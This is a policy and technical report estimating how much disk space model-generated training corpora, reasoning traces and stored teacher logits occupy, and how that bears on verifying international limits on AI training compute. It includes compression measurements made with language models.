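# The storage size and concealability of large model-generated training corpora

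## What a model-generated corpus is and how its size is counted

A model-generated corpus is a collection of text that AI models have written and that someone keeps for training other models. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. During training, a developer feeds a model a very large number of tokens and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts the text well. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user, a program, or a web page rewritten as a tutorial. Early language models learned from books, Wikipedia and web pages that people had written. Developers now produce part of their training text by inference, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls such synthetic data a standard component of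 training.

The size of these collections matters to people who design international limits on AI, because the usual proposal restricts training and lets inference continue.

### Why a limit on training leaves stored text out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. It defines a "training run" as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters (its weights, roughly). Generating text changes no parameters, so under that definition a data center could run an existing model continuously and save all its output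 without this counting as a training run.

The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data generation, so its limits on research could plausibly apply to someone who invents a better way of generating training text. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must also report all the training data beforehand. But the training article doesn't require a developer to report text that they generate by a known method and store without planning such a run.

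A cap on training compute limits how large a corpus is useful. By a common rule of thumb, one training pass takes six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters could train on half a trillion tokens for about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the level at which monitoring starts. One pass over a trillion tokens would bring a model with about 170 billion parameters to the 10^24 ceiling. The most relevant corpus size is therefore around a trillion tokens, though a larger one would be useful to a holder who expects the cap to end or plans to break it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at a fixed scale to grow more capable as algorithms and data improve.

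Even a perfect check that chips are used only for inference would not flag a data center that spent all its time generating training text, because generating text is inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods discusses how states could test the claim "I'm only using these chips for inference." One method is to limit the speed of the network links between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the tokens of inference but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype built on AI chips and tested with both compliant and cheating workloads.

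The EU AI Act counts some of the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP among rules that are "silent" on inference. That is right about inference for serving customers but too strong about inference for generating data. An explanatory passage of the Act (European Commission, *Recital 111*) includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute when the purpose is to enhance that model before deployment. The threshold triggers obligations for the developer but bans nothing. It also applies to a model, and a stored corpus may not be tied to one yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, names synthetic data among the practices that blur the phases of a model's life on which compute thresholds rely.

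In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calls the practice "not so interesting" for governance on its own, because its main direct effect is to let developers resume scaling up pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text). That seems correct without a cap on scaling, but where a treaty blocks scaling, the generated text can accumulate instead.

### Four kinds of corpus

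Synthetic pretraining text is the largest kind of model-generated corpus in common use. Some of it is new writing on set topics, and much of it is web pages rephrased by a model. To test which rephrasings help, Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite web text into about 10.5 billion tokens for each setting, mixed the result half and half with original web pages, and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Training on the best ordinary web collection gave an average score of 13.77 across twelve benchmarks. Training on mixtures with pages rewritten as mathematical word problems gave 15.31, as tables 14.83, as question-and-answer lists 14.45, and as tutorials 14.30.

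The generator could be small. With the word-problem prompt, a model of one billion parameters produced better training text than one of 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). A more complicated rewriting prompt gained from a four-billion-parameter generator, so the minimum adequate size depends on the task. A treaty that permitted only modest models for inference would therefore barely hinder the production of rephrased text. The result probably doesn't carry over to corpora meant to pass on a strong model's skill, since rephrasing mostly restates what the source page contained, and the largest student in the experiments had only 6.2 billion parameters.

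Instruction data consists of requests paired with answers. Developers use it after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The documents are short, often a few hundred tokens, and the collections are small compared with pretraining corpora.

Reasoning traces are the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and they commonly run to thousands of tokens per problem. Developers can be selective about which traces they keep in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Ord describes generating many proofs or programs with an expensive reasoning model, keeping the good ones and training the next model on them.

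Agent records are logs of a model working with tools. They include the commands the model issued and the output it got back, such as file contents, search results and error messages. The model did not write the tool output, but the record is of little use for training without it, so it counts toward the size here. The size also depends heavily on how sessions are logged, because a model usually receives the whole history again at every step. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, while a log that saves the full input and output of each step holds about 2.5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated.

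Any of the four can also include stored logits, the generating model's scores for possible next tokens. A student model that learns to match these scores gets more information from each token than it would from the text alone.

### From tokens to bytes

The size of a corpus on disk follows from four quantities:

bytes = tokens × bytes per token × (1 + metadata share) / compression ratio

Here, "tokens" means everything the trained model will read, including tool output. Metadata is anything else the holder stores with them, such as source addresses, quality scores and the name of the generating model. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so 20x means the compressed file is one twentieth of the original size.

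The number of bytes per token depends on how the corpus is stored. In plain text, an English letter takes one byte and a token takes about four, with averages for large English collections ranging from roughly 3.4 to 4.5. A corpus can also be stored as a list of each token's number in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can represent 65,536 different numbers, which was enough for many older vocabularies, but the vocabulary Niklaus and colleagues used has 128,256 entries. Three bytes would be enough for that, but programmers usually use four because computers handle that width natively, and the numbers then take about as much space as the English text.

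Most public datasets are published as column files such as Parquet, which store all the texts together, all the source addresses together, and so on, with each column compressed separately. The size shown on a download page is therefore usually the compressed size, and dividing it by four bytes per token gives too few tokens.

A trillion tokens of English at four bytes each take up 4 × 10^12 bytes, or 4 terabytes (TB), which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The table changes one or two terms in this calculation at a time. The 3x compression ratio and the 25% metadata share are assumptions for illustration.

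| A trillion tokens, stored as | Bytes per token | Metadata share | Compression ratio | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain text | 4 | 0 | 1x | 4 TB |
| English, two-byte token numbers | 2 | 0 | 1x | 2 TB |
| English, plain text with metadata | 4 | 0.25 | 1x | 5 TB |
| The same in a compressed column file | 4 | 0.25 | 3x | 1.7 TB |
| Program code, plain text | about 3 | 0 | 1x | 3 TB |
| Chinese, plain text | about 4.5 | 0 | 1x | 4.5 TB |
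| English, with 50 stored logits per token | 304 | 0 | 1x | 304 TB |

Code has fewer bytes per token because brackets, operators and short names each tend to take up a token. The standard encoding uses three bytes for a common Chinese character, and a vocabulary designed for Chinese covers around one and a half characters per token. An older vocabulary might need one or more tokens per character, which would give the same documents a much higher token count but the same number of bytes. Comparisons of token counts between developers who use different vocabularies can therefore be misleading.

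The amount that metadata adds to a corpus's size depends mostly on document length. If each record carries 400 bytes of labels, they add 20% to an instruction answer of 500 tokens (2,000 bytes) and 1% to a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens (40,000 bytes). In a corpus of rephrased pages, storing each original with its rewrite adds nearly 100%.

Logits take up far more space than everything else. The table's logits row assumes 50 candidates for each position, with four bytes for each candidate's token ID and two for its score. Storing a two-byte score for each of the 128,256 entries in a vocabulary would take more than 250,000 TB for the same trillion tokens, so in practice anyone who stores logits at this scale keeps only the highest-scoring candidates.

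The token count is the easiest term to get wrong. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens but released a dataset of 486 billion. Ord's procedure for proofs discards most attempts by design. An inspector who estimated a corpus's size from the inference compute used to generate it would therefore overestimate, perhaps severely. Published training totals can also lead to overestimates, because a developer may train on the same text several times but store it once.

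### Size, concealment and proof

Inspectors need a verification target, something they can count, measure or observe to decide whether a party is keeping a rule. AI chips work well as targets because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, computing power is quantifiable and few companies have much of it. Inspectors can also calculate a corpus's size with the formula above, but only if they already have the file or a trustworthy account of it.

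The size of a corpus is therefore a weaker guide to how hard it is to find than it seems. Four terabytes might turn up in a routine inventory at a declared site, which a party has reported and opened to checks, while 300 terabytes of logs might go unnoticed in a company that stores a thousand times as much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods built around the use of thousands of AI chips for months. It divides the work into checking the uses that a party declares and finding the ones it doesn't, with the aim in both cases of identifying which models, data and code were involved. Data comes under these methods when chips process it, but storing text requires no AI chips.

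Discovering a corpus might not prove a breach, and arms control has long faced the same problem. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on verifiable limits for AI, discusses the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could detect a tremor but could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The governments failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

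The ambiguity is worse for a corpus in one respect, because its definition depends on its purpose. A company that serves a model to the public keeps records of conversations, reasoning and tool use to bill customers, fix faults and investigate abuse. Those records can be byte-for-byte identical to a corpus of instruction data, reasoning traces and agent records, and they become one when somebody decides to train on them. Holding either would be legal under the wording of Scher and colleagues' training article. For a discovered file to count as a violation, the parties would have to forbid something about the text itself, such as keeping it beyond a set time or passing it to someone else, and then find a test that distinguishes a forbidden archive from an ordinary one.

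## How large known corpora are

The largest corpora of generated text with published sizes contain two to three trillion tokens, or roughly 8 to 12 TB as plain text. Open collections of reasoning traces are much smaller, usually well under 1 TB. These figures cover text alone, and also saving the generating model's scores multiplies the size by ten to tens of thousands.

### Published pretraining corpora

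The chip maker NVIDIA has released the two largest known model-generated corpora. One of them, Nemotron-CC, is built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports 6.3 trillion tokens in total, 1.9 trillion of them model-generated. Models produced these by rewriting pages, either to clean up poor ones or to get several versions of good ones.

A second collection followed in August 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* lists 6,586 billion tokens by category, of which 3,360 billion are ordinary crawled pages. The plainly generated categories (rewritten pages, question-and-answer pairs, their translations into 15 languages, synthetic code, and several sets of worked answers) total 3,020 billion tokens, or 46% of the collection. Another 206 billion tokens of mathematics are harder to classify, because a model cleaned up some of the pages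 and regenerated others. The generated share is therefore between 3.0 and 3.2 trillion tokens. Two modest-sized models wrote most of it, Mistral-Nemo-12B (1,629 billion tokens) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (879 billion). The web portion is an updated version of Nemotron-CC, so adding the two releases would count a lot of text twice.

The other public corpora are at least six times smaller. FinePhrase, released by Niklaus and colleagues, has 486 billion generated tokens in 1.35 billion documents. They also list three earlier corpora: REWIRE, with 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model; SYNTH, with 80 billion; and Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, with 25 billion. Pleias, the French company that made SYNTH, puts it nearer 75 billion tokens; rounding or a different vocabulary could explain the difference. Its announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), describes a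 fully synthetic dataset generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

BeyondWeb is harder to measure because it is a method of rewriting web pages, with no corpus to download. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* reports a one-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. When the company tested rival synthetic datasets, it drew 40% of the training tokens from them and the rest from the ordinary web. If it used the same mix for its own method, the trillion-token run contained about 400 billion generated tokens. Datology AI also helped prepare a seven-trillion-token training set for another company's model. BeyondWeb text was only one part of that set, so the set's total size of 28 TB is an upper limit on the BeyondWeb text, and probably a loose one.

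In the table, every size is a calculation at four bytes per token.

| Corpus | Total tokens | Generated tokens | Generated text, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 | 6.6 trillion | 3.0 to 3.2 trillion | 12 to 13 TB |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 7.6 TB |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | all | 1.9 TB |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | all | 1.6 TB |
| SYNTH | 75 to 80 billion | all | 0.3 TB |
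| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | all | 0.1 TB |
| BeyondWeb (unpublished) | up to 7 trillion | unknown | below 28 TB |

Model-generated training corpora grew quickly. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) begins with Microsoft's Phi-1, a small 2023 model trained on about 7 billion tokens in total. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 400 billion generated tokens, and Nemotron-CC then reached 1.9 trillion. Tramel also puts Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the "trillions" but gives no specific number.

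### From token counts to files on disk

Developers usually publish tokens and leave out bytes. NVIDIA does so in both of its releases. Where a dataset page does show a size in bytes, it can mean several different things. *Dataset Info*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face (the site that hosts most public AI datasets), distinguishes four:

- the download size, which is the compressed size if the source files are compressed
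- the dataset size, which is the size of the unpacked tables on the user's disk
- the sum of those two, which the software uses to check for free space
- the storage that the whole repository occupies on the site, including images and documentation

The combined size counts the same text twice, because it adds the download size to the unpacked size. A trillion tokens might have a download size of 1.8 TB, an unpacked size of 4 TB and a combined size of 5.8 TB, all of them correct.

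The compression ratio in that example comes from a real case. Common Pile is a large collection of openly licensed text, mostly by human authors, with a documented size of about 8 TB. In *Clarification on Dataset Size Discrepancy*, a user reports downloading every file, ending up with 3.6 TB, and asks whether some of the data is missing. The files were compressed, which probably explains the whole difference and implies a ratio of about 2.2x. A treaty declaration would need to specify whether it gave the compressed or uncompressed size, or an honest party could appear to have hidden half its data.

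The ratio of bytes to tokens also varies with file format. The Pile, an older collection of mixed text, has 3.41 bytes per token, at the low end of the usual range. C4, a web corpus, takes up 1,077 GB in its usual download for about 156 billion tokens, or 6.9 bytes per token. The text alone can't plausibly account for that many bytes, so the format must add a good deal.

Published measurements like these come from human-written text. Generated English should be in the same range, since a token covers about the same number of letters whoever wrote the text, though mathematics and tables will have fewer bytes per token. The figure of four bytes per token is least reliable for the 558 billion translated tokens in NVIDIA's second release.

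An average FinePhrase document has only 360 tokens, so 400 bytes of labels on each one would add 28% to the total.

A publisher can also release a corpus without its text. Alongside the 6.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA released metadata that lets users rebuild a 747-billion-token collection of source code from public repositories. Until they need the code, users can store the metadata instead of 2 TB or more of text.

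### Instruction data, reasoning traces and agent records

The largest open set of request-and-answer data is part of the same NVIDIA release. Its four categories of "SFT" text (supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples) total 336 billion tokens (1.3 TB), of which 191 billion are mathematics. NVIDIA published the set as pretraining data, so it falls between instruction data and a pretraining corpus.

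For most other collections, the public figure is a row count. Hugging Face lists 5.47 million rows for OpenMathReasoning, 3.91 million for the Llama-Nemotron post-training set and 753,000 for OpenCodeReasoning. OpenThoughts3, an open collection from 2025, has 1.2 million traces. Row counts are a poor guide to storage size, since a row might hold a short answer or a very long derivation. The table below assumes an average of 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per row, at four bytes per token.

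| Trace collection | Rows | Size, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.47 million | 44 to 440 GB |
| Llama-Nemotron post-training set | 3.91 million | 31 to 310 GB |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 10 to 96 GB |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 753,000 | 6 to 60 GB |

Even the top of these ranges would fit on a laptop. Agent datasets have fewer but longer rows. A public collection called agent-data-collection has 225,000 rows, which would take up 90 GB if each were a 100,000-token session.

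The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly trained its GLM-4.5 model (2025) on much more, about 500 billion tokens of reasoning text, which would take up 2 TB. The company may have stored less, since this is the total used in training.

### What closed developers disclose

Developers who keep their training data private say they use generated text but seldom say how much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lists internally generated synthetic data among the model's training sources but gives no quantity. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, names GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5 as models whose developers report heavy use of rewritten text or real gains from it. Its summary is second-hand and also gives no token counts.

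Microsoft published Phi-4 and described its training data but did not release the corpus. Tramel reports that generated text made up about 40% of the training mix and totaled about 400 billion tokens. The whole run covered around ten trillion tokens, about four trillion of them generated, so Microsoft must have trained on each generated token about ten times on average. An inspector who knew only the length of the run and the share of generated text would have estimated the corpus at 16 TB, when it was actually about 1.6 TB.

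The same gap is smaller for NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and released 6.6 trillion tokens, which it called the majority of the data. If "majority" refers to tokens, the full corpus held less than 13.2 trillion, so the model saw each token at least one and a half times on average.

The sizes of the rest can only be estimated. The largest training totals that developers have published are in the tens of trillions of tokens. NVIDIA reports more than 20 trillion for a 2026 model and lists synthetic generation among its collection methods, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max. If all 36 trillion tokens were generated and none repeated, the corpus would be 144 TB. A more realistic guess is roughly 20 to 35 TB. This assumes that 46% of the tokens were generated, as in NVIDIA's second release, which reduces the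 total to 66 TB, and that training made two or three passes over the data.

These estimates could be too low for a developer that trained on much more text than anyone has reported. They also leave out generated text that a developer stores but doesn't train on, such as rejected drafts and records of customer use. Still, the text of a frontier developer's whole synthetic pretraining corpus probably fits on a handful of hard drives, and only a very large error in the estimates would change that conclusion.

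### Text stored with the teacher's scores

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers who want the student to learn from the teacher's scores as well as its text can run the teacher once, save the scores to a file and train students from it. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, point out that the teacher can then run on cheaper machines without fast links. An agreement that limited the links between chips would therefore do little to stop someone from building such a file.

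Saving every score for a trillion tokens takes 200 PB (a petabyte is 1,000 TB) with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score. Published figures are within a factor of about two of this. Anshumann and colleagues give 128 PB per trillion tokens for Llama 3, which has about 128,000 vocabulary entries. This is one byte per score. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses a 100,000-token vocabulary and gives 200 kB per position in its text, but its storage table implies half that. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, calculate 303,872 bytes per position for Qwen3-8B, which has a larger vocabulary, at two bytes per score. That would be 304 PB per trillion tokens.

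In practice, developers save shorter lists, whose size depends on how many scores they keep per token and how many bytes each entry takes. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* fits an entry into three bytes, with 17 bits for the token and 7 for a rounded probability. Khanbayov and Kurban assume six bytes. At a middle figure of four bytes, keeping 64 scores per token takes 256 TB for a trillion tokens.

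| Stored for each token | Bytes per token | Size for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 | 4 TB |
| 12 scores at 3 bytes | 36 | 36 TB |
| 64 scores at 3 bytes | 192 | 192 TB |
| 64 scores at 4 bytes | 256 | 256 TB |
| 100 scores at 6 bytes | 600 | 600 TB |
| 256 scores at 6 bytes | 1,536 | 1.5 PB |
| Final hidden state of Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 8.2 PB |
| All scores, 100,000-token vocabulary | 200,000 | 200 PB |
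| All scores, Qwen3-8B | 303,872 | 304 PB |

Anshumann and colleagues tested how many of a teacher model's scores a student needs by training a 300-million-parameter student from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and comparing prediction error, where lower is better. Training on text alone gave an error of 2.81, and training on the teacher's full set of scores gave 2.75. Keeping only the 12 highest scores gave 2.87, worse than using no scores, while keeping the top 100 gave 2.77.

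Short lists of top scores make the teacher look more certain than it is. If the list omits every unlikely token, the student learns that those tokens never occur. Anshumann and colleagues instead drew tokens at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens turn up occasionally and the estimate is right on average. With about 12 tokens per position, the error was 2.75, the same as with the full scores. They repeated the test with Llama-3-8B as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion tokens of web text. The student scored 55.6 on a set of language tasks after ordinary training, and 57.5 with either 12 sampled scores or all of them.

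The gain is modest, about two points for a file nine or ten times the size of the text. It's unclear whether 12 scores would be enough for much larger student models, since the largest in these experiments had 3 billion parameters. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) saves the 100 largest probabilities per position, and the recent papers that Khanbayov and Kurban review keep between 10 and 128.

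Khanbayov and Kurban show that a list of scores can determine the full set only if it has at least one more score than the model's final hidden state has entries. The final hidden state is the list of numbers that a language model multiplies by a fixed matrix to compute its scores. It has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B, so a list for that model needs at least 4,097 scores. Every list length they found in the literature is 14 to 500 times below the threshold for its teacher model. In their training runs, however, the information lost by using short lists mattered less than the choice of teacher and student, which fits the finding that a dozen well-chosen scores provide much of the benefit of the full set.

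Their alternative is to save the hidden state and rebuild all the scores from it during training. This takes 8,192 bytes per position, 1/37 as much as the full scores, and loses nothing apart from rounding. According to their review, DeepSeek already does this. The holder also needs the fixed matrix, which is part of the teacher's weights. For Qwen3-8B it would take up about 1.2 GB, which is negligible next to 8 PB of hidden states.

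Saving scores for only some of the documents also reduces storage. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* kept 64 sampled scores per token for the 20% of documents that a small student model was most uncertain about, which takes about 38 TB per trillion tokens. The average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 61.9 to 64.4, the same as with all the scores for all the documents. The training set was only 80 million tokens, so this is weak evidence about a trillion-token corpus.

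At the scale of a trillion tokens, a developer can probably get most of the benefit of stored scores in 40 to 250 TB of storage. Sizes in the petabytes are possible, but they suit a developer who wants to use one file for many different students, and nobody would choose them for concealment.

### How small a corpus can be and still matter

Two papers from early 2025 are usually cited as evidence that a tiny corpus can be powerful. One is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which started with 59,000 questions and reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. It narrowed these to 1,000 by removing questions that smaller models could already solve, then sampling across subjects with a preference for long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 AI chips.

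The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest for strong American high school students. The original model solved 8 problems. The model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected examples solved 15, or 17 when the researchers forced it to keep thinking past the points where it would have stopped early. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, and training on a random 1,000 gave 11. The one-problem difference between 15 and 16 is not meaningful, but the gap between 15 and 11 suggests that selecting the examples helped.

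*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on only 817 examples, raising its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered the score to 6.5%. If traces in either small set average about 5,000 tokens, the set is around 20 MB.

Neither result shows that a few megabytes can carry a frontier model's ability, because both groups began with a model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens, many of them mathematics, and whose weights take up about 65 GB. The examples taught it to work at length and check its work, using knowledge it already had. Ye and colleagues tested this directly by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only about 10% on the AIME.

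Tramel cites a finding that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule of thumb, the five million tokens in a set like s1's would suit a model with 250,000 parameters, which could barely produce a coherent sentence.

For an agreement on training, the small sets matter mainly when someone already has the weights of a strong model, which they could then fine-tune almost undetectably. Five passes over five million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It is less clear how much they would gain today, because the models in these experiments had never been trained to reason at length, while most leading open models of 2026 already have been and so already have the easy part of the improvement.

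*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million traces to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 53% on the 2025 AIME and 54% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The trace set is between 500 and 5,000 times the size of s1's. The comparison is rough because the contest year, the teacher and the starting model all differ, but it's consistent with a weaker starting model needing more examples to reach a similar level.

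Reasoning text also helps when a developer adds it earlier in training. Tramel describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning data. Its coding score rose from 41% to 50%, and the advantage grew after fine-tuning. The reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens, or at most 0.8 TB.

Training a model from scratch takes an even larger corpus, though the generated part can be a small fraction of it. Niklaus and colleagues varied the generated share of a 21-billion-token training run from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat the baseline score of 13.8, and the best, at 60% to 80%, reached 16.8. Even the 10% share, which is 2.1 billion tokens or about 8 GB, improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Generated text did worse on its own. Pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.32 alone and 14.30 when mixed half and half with web pages. Anyone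 can download web pages, so the holder of a generated corpus only has to store the generated part.

By the same approach, a model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Tramel reports that a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text speeds up learning most, which would mean about 600 billion generated tokens, or 2.4 TB. If the developer used each of them four times, which is about where Tramel reports that repetition begins to harm ordinary models, 150 billion tokens would be enough. They would take up 0.6 TB, slightly more than a third of the REWIRE corpus.

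Phi-4's ten passes suggest that the real minimum could be lower, because a curated corpus may tolerate more repetition than web text. But the one-third mixture comes from experiments on rewritten web pages, and a corpus meant to pass on a strong model's skill in research or programming might need many more tokens. No published experiment has tried to transfer that kind of ability to a model at this scale.

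## How far generated text can be compressed

Ordinary compression software shrinks a trillion tokens of generated English from 4 TB to between 0.4 and 1.5 TB. A language model used as a compressor can shrink the same text to about 200 GB, but decompressing it requires running the model over every token, which probably takes tens of thousands of chip-hours and could take a few hundred thousand.

### The entropy bound

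Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits and recovers it exactly. It gives short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a limit on how well this can work. If a source produces each symbol x with probability P(x), no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source:

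H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, while a coin that always lands heads has zero entropy because there is nothing to record. An ideal code uses −log₂ P(x) bits for symbol x, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten.

A language model supplies the probabilities that such a code needs. Training raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Apart from the choice of unit, the loss that training minimizes is the number of bits an ideal code would need to store the text. A model that predicts text better therefore also compresses it better.

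Generated text is a special case because anyone who has the model, the prompts and the sampling settings knows the true P, the probabilities from which the model drew each token. The entropy is then the randomness that sampling added. Where the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, recording the choice takes less than a tenth of a bit on average. If the model always picks its most likely token, the entropy given the prompt is zero and the prompts alone should be enough to regenerate the text, though in practice a second run often differs slightly.

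### Arithmetic coding, step by step

A token with a probability of 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but a file can't hold a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, it divides the current interval among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then keeps the slice for the token that came next.

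The table shows this for the sentence "the tea is hot", with made-up probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Slice of the current interval | Interval afterwards | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.2 | 2.32 |
| tea | 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.100 to 0.110 | 4.32 |
| is | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.100 to 0.105 | 1.00 |
| hot | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.101 to 0.103 | 1.32 |

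The final interval is 0.002 wide, the product of the four probabilities. The coder needs to store only a number inside it, and ten binary digits, 0001101000, are enough. They stand for 104/1,024, or about 0.1016, and any longer number that begins with them also falls inside the interval. The ideal length is 8.97 bits, so rounding adds about one bit per text, regardless of the text's length. As plain text, the sentence's 14 characters take up 112 bits.

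The decoder runs the same model from the beginning, so "the" again gets the slice from 0 to 0.2. The stored number falls inside that slice, so the first token must be "the". The decoder feeds "the" back into the model and gets the next set of probabilities, and the number now falls in the slice for "tea". It continues until it reaches the stored length of the text. It can't skip ahead, because the probabilities at each step depend on all the tokens before it.

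### The cost of the wrong model

The holder of a corpus may not have the model that wrote it, or may prefer a smaller and faster one. If the text comes from distribution P and the coder uses the probabilities Q of another model, the average cost per token is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so any mismatch makes the file larger on average.

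Suppose that after "the soup is" the generating model gives "hot" a probability of 1/2 and "cold" and "ready" 1/4 each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. If the compressing model instead gives "ready" 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, the average code length is 1.75 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence, and it makes the file 17% larger than necessary. Fine-tuning the compressing model on similar text can remove some or all of this excess, but it cannot reduce the average below 1.5 bits.

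### Measured compression ratios

Mao, Pirk and Xue (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Large Language Model-Generated Text via Next-Token Prediction*, tested 14 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters as compressors on eight datasets of generated text. The main results use Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary compressors on the same files, including gzip and Zstandard at a very high setting. Gzip and Zstandard replace repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies.

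| Dataset | Written by | gzip | Zstandard | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | GPT-3 | 2.7x | 4.2x | 14.6x |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.3x | 5.9x | 15.2x |
| Research abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 3.5x | 5.3x | 17.0x |
| Clinical notes | GPT-3.5 | 5.7x | 10.0x | 17.8x |
| Program code | Mixtral-8x7B | 3.5x | 4.9x | 20.4x |
| Film reviews | ChatGPT | 4.3x | 6.5x | 22.3x |
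| Travel book | LongWriter | 3.4x | 5.7x | 23.1x |
| Physics problems | GPT-4 | 5.2x | 7.1x | 23.8x |

The abstract reports compression of more than 20x for language models and 3x for gzip. The 20x figure is a little generous, because only four of the eight datasets exceeded it and the average was 19x. An early test in the same study, limited to encyclopedia text, code and mathematics, found 2.7x to 4.3x for gzip and 4.2x to 5.9x for Zstandard. Zstandard is a fairer comparison than gzip. The language model's compressed files were 1.8 to 4.2 times smaller than Zstandard's, with the smallest advantage on clinical notes, which follow a fixed format and are very repetitive.

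Generated text looks about as compressible as human text when measured with simple statistics. Mao and colleagues compared Wikipedia sentences with a model's rewrites of them, calculating entropy from how often each character, word fragment and word occurs. Entropy was 4.67 bits per byte for generated text and 4.63 for human text when counting characters, 2.51 and 2.53 when counting word fragments, and 2.57 and 2.59 when counting words. They also looked for repeated phrases in three generated datasets and found few. In one of them, a set of clinical notes, the ten most common four-token sequences made up less than 1% of the text.

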